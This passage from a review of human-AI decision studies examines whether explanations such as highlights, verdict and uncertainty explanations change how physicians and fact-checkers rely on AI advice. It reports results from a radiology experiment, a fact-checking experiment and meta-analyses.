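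*Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024) compared two kinds of explanation in a randomised study of 220 physicians who read chest X-rays with simulated AI advice. One marked the relevant area of the X-ray, and the other showed a typical example of the suggested disease. When the advice was correct, physicians who saw the marked area made more accurate diagnoses than those who saw the example. They also spent less time considering the advice and were quicker to go along with it, whether it was right or wrong. Highlights may therefore save doctors time partly by discouraging a second look. Both groups saw explanations, so the study does not show how either kind compares with a prediction alone.

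### Fact-checking as a substitute for NLI

Few studies directly examine reliance on NLI highlights. People rarely need an NLI label for its own sake, and almost anyone can judge a pair of short sentences without help. The closest substitute is fact-checking, where someone must decide whether a source supports or contradicts a claim. The relation between the texts is the same, but the texts are longer and mistakes have consequences.

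Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, studied 208 people who checked eight claims with advice from a language model. For each claim, participants saw a verdict of true or false and a certainty score, and they could open the two documents behind the verdict. They then chose to use the AI's verdict or do more research. One group also saw a written explanation of the verdict. A second group saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty, made with the CLUE method from Sun's thesis. A third group saw text that only restated the verdict and the score.

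| | Uncertainty explanation | Verdict explanation | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's verdict when it was correct | 71.4% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Used the AI's verdict when it was wrong | 32.1% | 39.5% | 35.5% |
| Opened all the documents | 55% | 57% | 83% |

The explanations had no statistically significant effect on how often people used the AI's verdict, whether it was right or wrong. But people without an explanation were much more likely to open every document, so the written explanations seem to have replaced some of the reading. This did no measurable harm in the experiment, but it could if the explanations were persuasive and wrong, or if the documents were harder to open. In earlier studies that offered links to outside sources, only 10% to 28% of people clicked on them.

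Participants said they used the documents in 67.8% of their decisions, more than any other source of information. This fits the verification account, since the documents let people check the verdict. But every group could open them, so the study cannot show how much they reduced overreliance. People in early trials had read the documents and ignored the model, so the researchers steered participants towards the AI by adding a five-minute limit and asking them whether to use its verdict, rather than whether the claim was true. The figures for correct advice are also hard to interpret, because participants could ask for more research, which may be sensible caution even when the verdict is correct.

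Explanations can go wrong when they link phrases without their context. One claim in the study was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as went into building it. One document contained a denial that a professor had said this. The uncertainty explanation first listed the denial as evidence against the claim, then listed the words "will 'never generate' the energy invested" from the same sentence as agreeing with it. The words match the claim, but they are part of the statement being denied. A highlight that paired the two phrases would look like support, and only someone who read the whole sentence would see the mistake. Some participants found such explanations contradictory.

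The results on trust are less clear. Across all participants, those who reported more trust in the AI used its verdict more often (a correlation of 0.43). But within each of the three groups, Warren and colleagues report negative correlations, between −0.17 and −0.35. Because the groups differed so little in how often they used the verdict, the two results are unlikely to both be right, and neither supports strong conclusions about reliance.

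None of the groups saw simple word highlights. For evidence on these, Warren and colleagues cite earlier fact-checking studies in which attribution-based explanations did little to help people judge claims correctly but could lead them to rely on demonstrably wrong advice. One would expect this if the highlights made the model look competent without making its verdicts easier to check.

### What the meta-analyses add

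Because the results vary so much, it helps to combine the studies. Haag (2024), in *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance*, pooled 16 experiments on decisions with two possible answers. Each effect is standardized, meaning it is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of individual scores.

| Comparison | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
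| Advice with an explanation, compared with no advice | 0.48 | 0.21 to 0.75 |
| Advice with an explanation, compared with advice alone | 0.09 | −0.01 to 0.18 |
| The same, for feature attribution only | 0.06 | −0.05 to 0.18 |
| The same, for similar examples only | 0.18 | −0.43 to 0.80 |

Almost all of the benefit came from the advice. Feature attribution, the category that includes highlights, added a tiny effect that was statistically indistinguishable from zero. On the beer reviews, where individual scores varied by about six percentage points, an effect of 0.06 would mean less than half a percentage point of accuracy. Schemmer and colleagues' earlier meta-analysis of nine papers also found only a small, statistically insignificant advantage.

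Haag also rated each study's risk of bias, and the larger gains came mostly from the high-risk studies. Explanations appeared to add 0.38 in those studies and 0.07 in the low-risk ones, while the estimate for the group between was slightly below zero. The meta-analysis also found no significant difference between types of explanation, but the interval for similar examples is so wide that it provides little evidence about whether they work better than highlights.

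For average accuracy, these results favour the view that highlights add nothing to the prediction. They are weaker evidence about reliance, because Haag pooled the share of correct decisions, not how often people accepted wrong advice. A highlight that makes people accept all advice more readily can leave accuracy unchanged if gains on correct advice offset losses on wrong advice, which is close to what happened with the beer reviews. An average effect of zero can therefore hide the harm that the competence account predicts.

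The average can also hide benefits in tasks where an explanation makes checking much easier. Few tasks in these experiments resemble a large maze with the route drawn on it, and in many, people could judge the case about as quickly as they could study the explanation. The verification account predicts almost no effect for such tasks, so the meta-analyses do not refute it. But their results make it unreasonable to expect that adding highlights alone will improve decisions. Someone who wants to add highlights to an advice system should first measure how long users take to catch a wrong answer with and without them.
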